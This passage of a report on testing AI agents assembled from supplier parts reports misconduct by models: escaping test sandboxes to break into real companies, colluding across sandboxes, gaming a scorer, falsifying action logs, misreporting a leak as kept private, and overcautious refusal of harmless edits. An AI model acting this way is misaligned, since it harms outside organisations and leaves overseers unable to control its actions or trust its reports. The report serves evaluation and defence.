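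*VeriHarness* (2026) suggests that a checker that shares a model with the system it checks can still catch errors by looking up new evidence or concentrating on one narrow claim, although blind spots may remain. The refund agent's screening model would probably catch more if it fetched the order record itself instead of relying on the main model's account of it. Using a different model may also help. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), one review by the same model and one by a different model caught 56.7% of planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two same-model reviews, though some of the experiment's records were unreliable.

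Independence is not enough, either. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that a stronger model makes subtler mistakes, which a weaker checker misses more often even if the two share no weaknesses. So if the maker upgraded only the main model, the screening model's 5% could get worse while the main model's 2% improved.

### When do results for a part carry over to the whole?

Several researchers have put one model into different harnesses and compared its safety scores, and the scores often hold up.

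The best evidence for this comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks and scored 60,112 answers. Each model answered the questions directly and in three simple harnesses. One harness let the model use a few basic tools, and another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. On average, each of these two harnesses changed the safety score by less than one percentage point, within the two-point margin Gringras set in advance. The type of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in results, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%.

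The third harness split each question into smaller tasks, had the model work on them separately and combined the results. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points, apparently because most of the smaller tasks no longer included the multiple-choice options. The effect varied widely between models. On questions that test whether a model simply agrees with the user's opinion, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points in this harness and Llama 4 gained 18.8. These benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice, so they do not measure how a harness affects real actions such as payments.

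*AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents' actions on 1,000 sets of four related tasks that use the same tools and similar steps. Each set includes a task that looks risky but is permitted and a task that looks routine but is forbidden. A good agent completes the first and blocks the second. The paper compares 17 configurations: 14 models in the benchmark's own simple setup and three existing harnesses. Two of the harnesses, Codex and OpenClaw, ran GPT-5.5, and the third ran DeepSeek V4 Pro.

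In the simple setup, GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. Both figures barely changed in Codex. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 blocked just as many of the forbidden tasks and completed 36.6% of the permitted ones. A language model simulated the tools in these tests, and three harnesses are too few to support a general rule.

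Bisconti and colleagues also ran four of their nine models in other harnesses. The table below shows how often each model did something unsafe in the two studies. Rates can be compared within a row but not between the studies.

| Study | Model | Unsafe outcomes in the study's own setup | Unsafe outcomes in other harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 1.1% (Codex), 0.5% (OpenClaw) |
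| Yang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16.4% | 5.7% (DeepSeek's harness) |
| Bisconti and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.9% | 91.0% (Hermes), 91.0% (OpenClaw) |
| Bisconti and colleagues | GLM 5.1 | 20.6% | 21.8% (Hermes), 23.4% (OpenClaw) |
| Bisconti and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.5% | 24.4% (Claude Code) |
| Bisconti and colleagues | GPT-5.3 Codex | 23.1% | 3.8% (Codex) |

Four of the six models stayed within four percentage points of their original result. The other two became much safer but also less useful. In its harness, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 45.6% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, down from 55.9%. GPT-5.3 Codex rarely made even the harmless edits that the simulated employee requested. A refund agent that never issued a refund would also score well on safety, so an evaluator has to report how much legitimate work the agent completes.

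A model can comply with many more harmful requests inside a harness than on its own. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put four GPT models into five harnesses built for scientific research and gave them 50 harmful chemistry requests, with three tries at each. When the requests were stated plainly, GPT-5.2 complied with 2% of them on its own, but with 20%, 24% and 72% in three of the harnesses. Its low score on its own did not predict these increases. GPT-6-Luna complied no more often in any of the five harnesses than on its own. The researchers do not yet know which features of the harnesses caused the increases.

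A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may also still act on it when given tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open-weight models matching requests with and without tools. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The requests with tools also mentioned the tools by name, so the wording may account for part of the difference. Adding safety reminders to the instructions lowered the rate for all five models, but not to zero.

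Comparisons between models may carry over to a finished agent better than the failure rates themselves. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, tool use raised the average rate of failed refusals from 22.1% to 26.3% for proprietary models and from 40.7% to 47.7% for open-weight ones, so the proprietary models still did better. The refund agent's maker could reasonably use such scores to draw up a shortlist of models, but not to estimate how often the finished agent will fail. Even the ranking can change between setups. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest failure rate in the original setup of *Boiling the Frog*, but its rate in Claude Code was much higher than that of GPT-5.3 Codex in Codex.

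A model's score seems most likely to carry over when the harness gives the model much the same task as the test did. The refund agent's harness supplies translated emails, order records and notes from earlier conversations, so a test of the main model on short English emails is weaker evidence than a test on the text the harness sends.

Some properties of a part still hold in the finished agent whatever the other parts do, because they hold for every input. If ordinary code in the harness compares the sender's email address with the one on the order record before every payment, and blocks the payment when they differ, no output from the main model can get that payment through. The maker can test that code separately and rely on the result in the finished agent, provided that every payment goes through it. A modular safety case needs guarantees of this kind, though this one assumes that the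 order server returns the right record.

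## What does a test miss when it replaces outside services with substitutes?

The refund agent's address check depends on the order server, so the agent's maker would like to test the whole agent on thousands of refund requests. Testing on the real services would move real money, expose customers' records to an unapproved agent, and incur charges from each supplier. Live order records also change between runs, which makes scores hard to compare.

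Evaluators use substitutes for the real services. A substitute order server can hold the same 500 invented orders in every run, and a substitute payment API can confirm a refund without paying anyone. The result applies to the agent in real use only if the substitutes behave like the services they replace. Ariane 5's engineers, for example, simulated one unit in system tests, and the real unit failed in flight.

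### What a substitute leaves out

A simple substitute copies how a service behaves when it is working normally. The table gives invented examples of problems this could hide in the refund agent.

| Real service | Simple substitute | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
| At busy times, the order server takes a minute to answer or returns an error | Answers at once, every time | The harness stops waiting, and the main model proposes a refund without having seen the order |
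| Customers write the delivery notes in order records, and a fraudster can put instructions there | Holds short, harmless notes | The main model follows the fraudster's instructions |
| An old setting lets the maker's account read other shops' orders | Holds one shop's orders | The agent puts a stranger's address in a reply |
| A refund leaves the shop's bank account, and the shop can't easily get it back | Resets after each run | Fraudsters learn that no person reviews refunds under $200, and send more requests |

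A substitute may also repeat its makers' mistakes. Suppose the payment API expects amounts in cents, but the maker's programmers misread the documentation and write both the harness and the substitute to use dollars. A $140 refund goes through correctly in every test, but with the real API, the harness sends 140 and the customer gets $1.40.

The maker can find some of these differences by sending the same requests to the real service and the substitute and comparing the answers. It could look up a few orders it placed itself on the order server. It could also use the payment API to refund small amounts to accounts it owns, which would expose the mistake about cents. Rare errors and hostile text probably won't turn up in such a small sample, so the maker has to add them to the substitute on purpose, and it can add only the ones it thinks of.

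### The Singapore and Korea test

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports the results of a joint test in which the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes each built an environment for the same 12 tasks. The tasks included handling refunds, welcoming new employees, booking flights and writing public help articles. The researchers wanted to know whether agents leak passwords, personal data or internal notes during ordinary work, so none of the tasks involved an attacker.

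Each institute ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for 720 runs in all. A fourth model played the user and graded the runs against yes-or-no criteria, such as whether an email to another company contained internal notes.

The agents reached all their tools through MCP servers, many adapted from widely used ones. Most of the tools ran on the institutes' own machines, including file storage, databases, a blog and a code repository. This kept agents from doing irreversible damage and let the researchers set dates to fit each story. The researchers also disguised local addresses and file paths that might have revealed the simulation, and left irrelevant files in place so that agents had to decide what to read. Slack, a workplace messaging service, was hard to copy, so agents posted to a real workspace where users could see the messages. Some of Singapore's substitutes had only some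 of the real tools' functions.

Agents generally protected obvious secrets such as passwords well, but did worse when the user pushed them or the context was subtler. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded details of the shop's supplier. In Singapore's runs, two of the three models met every correctness criterion each time but never met all the safety criteria. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, listed them in its message to the customer, and then reported that it had kept them private. Other agents put customers' information into public articles.

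Singapore's environment used mocked or local tools and Korea's used live or local ones, so their results give a rough comparison of mocked and live tools. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent met every correctness and safety criterion.

| Tasks | Model | Singapore's environment | Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six designed by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
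| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Six designed by Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than five percentage points. The large gap for Model B on Singapore's tasks comes from correctness, because the model met all the safety criteria in at least 98% of runs in both environments.

The two environments differed more consistently in how often agents reached the step at which they could have leaked something. When an agent never reached it, the grader marked the safety criterion as not applicable. On Singapore's tasks, this happened for at most 2.4% of criteria in Singapore's environment but for 5.5% to 12.8% in Korea's. Agents in the Korean environment therefore faced fewer of the situations the test was about, which a safety score alone would not show.

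None of these differences can be attributed to live tools, because the institutes also connected the simulated user differently and set different limits on run length, and Singapore excluded 17 unfinished runs. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce in independently built environments, even with shared tasks and criteria.

They also report problems with the simulated user, which replaced a person. In one flight-booking run, the agent said it could not find the reservation, and the simulated user made up a confirmation number and flight times. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began to act as an assistant, though this did not seem to affect the scores.

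The automatic grader was more reliable. People checked a 10% sample of runs and agreed with the grader on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore and 95.6% in Korea. In one disagreement, an agent had read only the titles of some software issues, so it never saw the secrets inside them. The grader marked this as safe handling, but the human reviewer said the run had not tested the agent's ability to remove secrets. Baek and colleagues still want people to check the grader's work where the stakes are high or the judgement is subtle.

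### When a model notices the substitute

A few agents in the flight-booking task wrote that they were in a test, and some then behaved differently. After the site rejected a card, one agent decided it was on a demonstration site and looked for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking page, so it made up a reservation and began adding the flights to the calendar. An evaluator can't tell from such a run what the agent would do on a site it believed was real.

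Agents in that study rarely mentioned the simulation, but a model can react to a test without writing that it has noticed one. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures on this. Reviewers looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that it was aware of being tested, and linked those signs to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the essay, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader doesn't know which way to correct the result.

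### When a sealed test reaches real services

Evaluators can also make the opposite mistake of connecting an agent to real services when they believe it can reach only substitutes. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reviews 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. It reports three incidents in which a model broke into real organisations' systems.

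All three took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers. The exercises asked the model to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic's prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither company knew. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests would have helped reveal the error sooner. It had relied on its assumption that Irregular had cut the environments off from the internet, much as a carve-out report relies on complementary controls.

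The first scan also missed some transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers all four, which involved seven runs:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not finish its exercise, found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and broke into its systems. It did so in four separate runs, and took user data.
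- **Claude Mythos 5** published a harmful software package in a public registry. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the environment shut the practice machine down after 24 hours. It broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped once it recognised that the company was real.
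- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It later broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

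In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. By September, it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from its run, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. In its written reasoning during the run, the model had clearly judged the results to be real only about 1% of the time.

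The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the internet was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might be real, but was about as likely as before to continue. When a message stated that the machine it was using was on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic now describes the model's behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, but maintains that a properly sealed environment would have prevented the incidents.

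The models did not all fail in the same way. Opus 4.7, which had identified the company as real, attacked much less when there were signs that it lacked permission, but further evidence that the company was real made no difference. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than as four independent model failures. A shared supplier explains how all four models got onto the internet but not what they did there, so a description of the tests needs to cover both.

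A test can cause harm even when the testers know the system is connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer provides internet access by default in its cyber tests.

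Irregular blamed its sandbox escape incidents on "human oversight" but maintained that a full test of a model's cyber abilities requires internet access, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Irregular says 'human oversight' responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular sells such tests, so it has an interest in the answer, but its claim is plausible because a model that could do damage with help from the open internet may look harmless in a sealed network.

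### Rebuilding the incidents with substitutes

To see how other models would behave, Anthropic rebuilt the situation with a simulated internet and an exercise that the models could not solve within the stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

In every harmful run, the model had concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, and in these tests it was right. The figures therefore can't show how many of those runs would have ended differently on the real internet. The automated system that ran the scenarios was also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Anthropic trusts the exact percentages less than the finding that Mythos 5 did worse than the newer models.

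Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on the AI platform Hugging Face. None of eight Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained on tasks open to cheating did in 38% of runs. The simulation can evidently elicit the attack from a model disposed to it, so the results for the other eight are some evidence that they are not. However, the simulation leaves out much of what happened in the original attack.

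### How OpenAI's agents broke out

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment and then entered Hugging Face's live systems. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

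OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks about exploiting software flaws. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and OpenAI intended the agents to have no contact with one another. But they all installed software from the same internal package repository, which does not keep its users' activity separate. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They noticed through the repository that other agents were running.

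About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The scoring program also did not work as people might assume. Within hours, agents found a way to produce passing answers without solving their tasks, but they held back because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not built that check, so such answers would have passed.

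The logs were not fully reliable either. In roughly 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. An evaluator who trusts the scorer and the logs without checking them would miss both problems.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and most of the messages. This was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their work covered only events up to 13 July and left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's account of the incident.

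The Anthropic and OpenAI cases call for different precautions. Irregular's environment had internet access, and trying to reach an outside website from each machine would probably have revealed it. At OpenAI, the same check could have found no access before the run and the agents could still have got out, because they used a previously unknown flaw. To guard against such flaws, evaluators also need to watch the agents while they work. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

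In both cases, agents looked elsewhere because their practice target was missing, broken or impossible to beat. A poor substitute can therefore push an agent towards the real service. Suppose the refund agent's substitute payment API returns an error for every refund, and a programmer has left the shop's real email account connected. The main model might then email a real customer to say that the money will arrive by another route.

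### Describing the test environment

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by other companies. It now requires organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. They should also check that each task can be solved, have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs, and monitor the runs live.

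Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements that the model has no access. If such a statement is false, the model may mistake real systems for simulated ones. An instruction still applies if the model turns out to have access, although in replays of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder of the limits was much less effective once the model had taken a few more steps.

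Together, these cases mean that the test environment and its supplier belong in the description of what an evaluator tested. For the refund agent, the description might read:

> We ran the refund agent on 2,000 invented emails from 3 to 7 August 2026, using the suppliers' own main, translation and screening models. A testing company built substitutes for the order server and the payment API. We compared both substitutes with the real services on 50 ordinary requests. The substitutes do not produce delays, errors or hostile text. Before each day's runs, we tried to reach the real services and the internet from the test environment, and could reach only the three models. A fourth model graded the runs, and a person checked one in ten.

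From this, the shop's manager can see that nobody has tested what the agent does when the order server is slow or a customer hides instructions in a delivery note. The manager also knows that the evaluators tested the seal themselves, and knows which company to ask about the substitutes if a real payment goes wrong in a way the test never showed.

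## How long does a result hold when a supplier can change its part?

Suppose the refund agent did well on its 2,000 invented emails between 3 and 7 August 2026, and its maker has changed nothing since. The agent may behave differently by September, because each of the five suppliers can change its own part without asking the maker and often without telling it.

### What a supplier can change

The table gives an invented example of each kind of change. Compressing a model means storing its numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run but can alter its answers.

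| What the supplier does | Effect on the refund agent | How the maker might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Puts a new model behind the same name | The main model reads order records differently | Repeated tests |
| Compresses a model or moves it to another host | The translation model gets more digits wrong | Comparison with earlier answers |
| Alters a safeguard | The main model's supplier blocks emails that mention medicines | More refusals in the logs |
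| Rewrites a tool description | The main model searches orders by surname instead of order number | Comparison with a saved copy of the text |
| Falls back to another model | A weaker model handles requests at busy times | The model name in each reply, if it is accurate |
| Withdraws a model | The harness gets an error | At once, unless a fallback hides it |

Changing a tool description can change the agent's behaviour even if every model stays the same, because the main model uses the descriptions to choose a tool. The order server supplies these descriptions. A few lines of code in the harness could stop the agent whenever a description differs from the copy the maker approved. That check would miss a change to how the search works if the operator kept the same description.

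Moving to another host can also matter when the model stays the same. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used data from late 2025 to study hosted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hosts of the same model differed in speed, error handling and the length of text they accept. If the translation model's new host accepts less text, the refund agent might lose the end of a long email. The researchers work for a company that measures these services, and their data covers only traffic through that company. They did not test whether the hosts' answers were equally good.

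### Does an API serve the model it names?

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several sets of tasks. Their study is now mainly of historical interest. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the versions were explicitly different, so the comparison could not show whether a supplier had changed a model behind a fixed name.

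Open-weight models allow a more direct test, because a researcher can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with those from the API. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this in summer 2024 for four Llama models sold by nine companies. They tested 31 endpoints, each being one model served by one company. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's released weights. Some were further from Meta's version than a different model would have been.

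Chauvin and colleagues instead compared each endpoint with its own past. Every hour for more than four months in 2025, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 affected open-weight models. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

The researchers had asked some suppliers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation, nobody outside these companies can tell how many of the changes were to the models and how many were to hardware or software.

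*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) is the newest large audit and covers OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many hosts. Parikh asked each endpoint 96 questions such as "Name a sound", four times each, and compared the one-word answers with profiles of 94 models. Of the 96 endpoints that could be scored, 92 matched the model they were listed as serving.

The host of one of the other four mismatched endpoints was selling Google's Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick. The endpoint's answers resembled Gemma's and usually identified the model as Gemma 4, and it billed exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 would use. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. By 20 October, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint. Another endpoint was probably serving the right model with reasoning switched off. Parikh could not resolve the remaining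 two mismatches, one of which was on the developer's own API.

Parikh also compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, and 22 of the 96 differed detectably. That figure may be slightly too high because the comparison group for the two genuine Mavericks included the false one, and all three were among the 22.

| Study | Endpoints | Share that differed or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 31 | 35% differed from the released weights |
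| Chauvin and colleagues, 2025 | 189 | 15% appeared to change at least once |
| Parikh, 2026 | 96 | 23% differed from other hosts of the same model; 4% did not match the model they named |

These percentages do not show a trend, because each study measured something different and more sensitive tests find more differences. Parikh reports that the test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of hosts that served the same model through OpenRouter. *KBF* (2026) reports that compressed versions of GLM-4.7 from five hosts all passed an identity test, but a more sensitive test distinguished three of them from the original.

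A detectable difference may also be harmless. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) traces one detected difference to a host that left out the space at the start of each reply. *AgentProv* (2026) looked for text that hosts add to requests by comparing the requests' token counts with those expected from the official format. Parikh reports that 44% of 75 endpoints departed from that format. But only nine had a constant surplus of tokens, which suggests a hidden prompt, and for five of those the surplus was a single token, hardly enough for an instruction.

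If an identity test finds a difference in a host, the refund agent's maker should therefore check whether the difference affects refunds before rejecting the host. It should also test the same endpoint it will use. On the day of Parikh's audit, four of ten calls to Llama 4 Maverick that left the choice of host to OpenRouter were billed at the token counts of the endpoint serving Gemma 4. A maker who relied on that default could have tested one model and then processed refunds with another.

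### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Suppliers can often announce a withdrawal in advance. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would retire six models from Copilot, its coding assistant, on 1 September, and suggested a replacement for each.

Anthropic's customers had no such warning in June. The company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an order under US export controls arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

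Companies with products built on Fable 5 responded in different ways. GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot the same day and told users which other Claude models still worked. The change was harder to see in Cursor, another coding tool. In *I select Fable in new Agent but get Composer instead*, a user called Paul_Harker reported choosing Fable 5 and getting a model called Composer 2.5. A reply in the thread, apparently from Cursor's staff, confirmed that requests were going to Composer without explanation while the menu still showed Fable. The thread doesn't show how many users this affected.

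If the refund agent's main model disappeared, GitHub's approach would stop refunds until the maker chose a replacement. Cursor's would keep refunds going with a model nobody had tested in the agent, and the logs might still show the old model's name. For software that pays out money, a visible stop is usually safer. A maker that can't let refunds stop should test a second model in advance and have the harness record every switch.

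Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls, and GitHub restored it to Copilot the same day, according to a post reproduced by traeai (2026). The service was slightly different, because Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique that prompted the order in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When it blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model worse after its return. These complaints are anecdotal, but more frequent fallbacks could explain some of them.

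The safeguards changed at other times too. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had covertly limited Fable 5's use for AI research, and backed down the day after launch. Anthropic has since rewritten the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained the classifier. A company that tested Fable 5 on 10 June and used it in July would have had a report that named the right model but didn't cover the new classifier or the fallback to Opus 4.8.

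### Fixed versions and notice clauses

Many suppliers sell versions of a model that they present as fixed. If they keep those versions unchanged, that removes one source of change, and OpenAI's record in Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring suggests that some do. But customers have few practical ways to check, and fixing the model doesn't necessarily fix the safeguards or hidden instructions around it. Parikh found that a one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens with xAI's Grok 4.7, compared with 12 with GPT-4o. Most of the extra tokens came from identical text that either xAI or OpenRouter added to every call. Whichever company adds that text could rewrite it without changing the model.

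With an open-weight model, the maker can also keep the host fixed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an evaluation that did this for two models. The evaluators assigned each run to one host, switched off fallbacks, checked the records of which host had answered, and reported results separately for each host. The maker could also remove the host as a supplier by running the model on its own computers. But as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes, access to a model's weights does not make it cheap to run.

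Suppliers eventually withdraw even fixed versions, so the maker also needs notice. A contract could require the supplier to announce changes 30 days ahead, which would leave time to test a replacement. That would not have helped on 12 June, when Anthropic itself had no warning. A supplier that has just discovered a way round its safeguards also has good reason to fix the problem before telling customers.

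A clause that refers only to "changes to the model" might not cover a new classifier, a different level of compression or a longer hidden prompt. For the refund agent, the clause should name these changes, along with changes of host and fallbacks. The maker would still need a way to detect changes that the supplier did not announce.

### How many runs does it take to notice a change?

The maker can keep a set of test emails and run it again at intervals. The difficulty is that a small test set misses all but very large changes. Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of emails, and the maker wants to know if that rises to 3%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates before and after, the number of runs needed on each version is approximately

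*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if nothing has changed, the test will still show a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. With rates of 1% and 3%, the term in square brackets is 0.0099 + 0.0291 = 0.039, and the squared difference is 0.0004. Each version therefore needs about 765 runs.

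| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Runs needed on each version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |
| 1% | 3% | about 765 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | about 7,800 |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | about 78,500 |

The number of runs needed to detect a tripling of the failure rate grows about tenfold each time failures become ten times rarer. Telling the old version from the new one takes about 8 failures on the old and 23 on the new. If the old version fails 0.1% of the time, it takes nearly 8,000 emails to produce 8 failures.

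The 2,000 emails from August would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to a little over 2%. But if wrong payments rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, the maker would expect about two failures before the change and six after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For rare and serious failures, repeated tests give much less protection than a check in the harness that blocks the payment.

The maker also has to run the baseline before the change, because it may not be able to access the old version afterwards. The emails need to vary, since 765 runs of one email would show only how the agent handles that email. Using the same emails on both versions can reduce the number of runs needed, because the maker can look only at the emails on which the versions differ.

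Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the maker tests once a month at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes is about 46%. A stricter level of 1% would reduce that to about 11%, but would raise the number of runs needed from 765 to about 1,140.

A cheaper approach is to monitor constantly for any change and run the full test only when there are signs of one. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that sending the prompt "x" every hour would cost $0.14 a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices. This method needs an API that returns token probabilities, which only 23% of reachable OpenRouter endpoints did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that uses only the output text and demonstrates it on 131 endpoints.

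If either method raised an alarm, the maker would know that the model's output had changed, but not whether the agent now sends more refunds to the wrong people. Either method could also miss a change that affects only certain requests, such as a safeguard that blocks emails about medicines. A dishonest supplier could learn to recognise the monitoring requests and answer them from a saved copy.

### Expiry dates and audit periods

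An audit report covers only its stated date or period. Until the next report arrives, companies often send customers a bridge letter, in which management states whether its controls have changed materially since the period ended. The letter usually covers no more than about three months. The auditor does not test or sign it, so it is much weaker evidence than the report.

A model supplier could write a similar letter, confirming that it had not changed the model, its compression, its hidden instructions or its safeguards since the maker's last test. The letter would be useful for changes that tests rarely detect. It would be weak evidence on its own, because the host of the false Maverick insisted it was serving the official release. The maker can also retest the supplier's part through the API.

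An expiry date on a result ensures that somebody decides whether it still holds. The safety case for the fictional RobotCorp, for example, lasts three months. Chauvin and colleagues' data gives a rough idea of how likely an endpoint is to change in that time. They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 years of combined monitoring, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 19% chance of changing at least once in three months, and about a 58% chance in a year.

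Suppliers differ widely from the average, ranging from no detected changes at OpenAI to 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks, so a three-month limit might be needlessly short for one supplier and too long for another. No practical expiry date would have helped with Fable 5, which Anthropic withdrew three days after release. The safety case therefore needs both a final date and a list of events that would end it early. For the refund agent, these events could include a new model version, a change of host, an altered tool description, a supplier notice or a monitoring alarm.

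Some results can still hold after a supplier changes its part. If the translation model moves to another host, the maker has to repeat the tests that involve translated emails. The result of the maker's separate test of the code that compares email addresses still holds, because that code has not changed.

When the safety case expires, the agent's behaviour also has to change, or it will keep issuing refunds without a valid safety case. The harness could send every refund to a person for approval until the maker has repeated the tests. If false alarms trigger this every few weeks, staff may start approving refunds without reading them, so the maker should confirm each alarm with a second check before requiring approvals.

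## What can suppliers' documents, certificates and legal duties establish?

The refund agent's maker can retest the translation model whenever an alarm goes off, but testing won't show which of the translation company's employees can read customers' messages. To find that out, the maker must rely on what the company discloses, what a third party has examined, or rights under a contract or law.

### Five kinds of evidence about a supplier

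The table ranks evidence by how directly it bears on the maker's own use of a supplier's part. The examples are invented.

| Evidence | What it could show about the refund agent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
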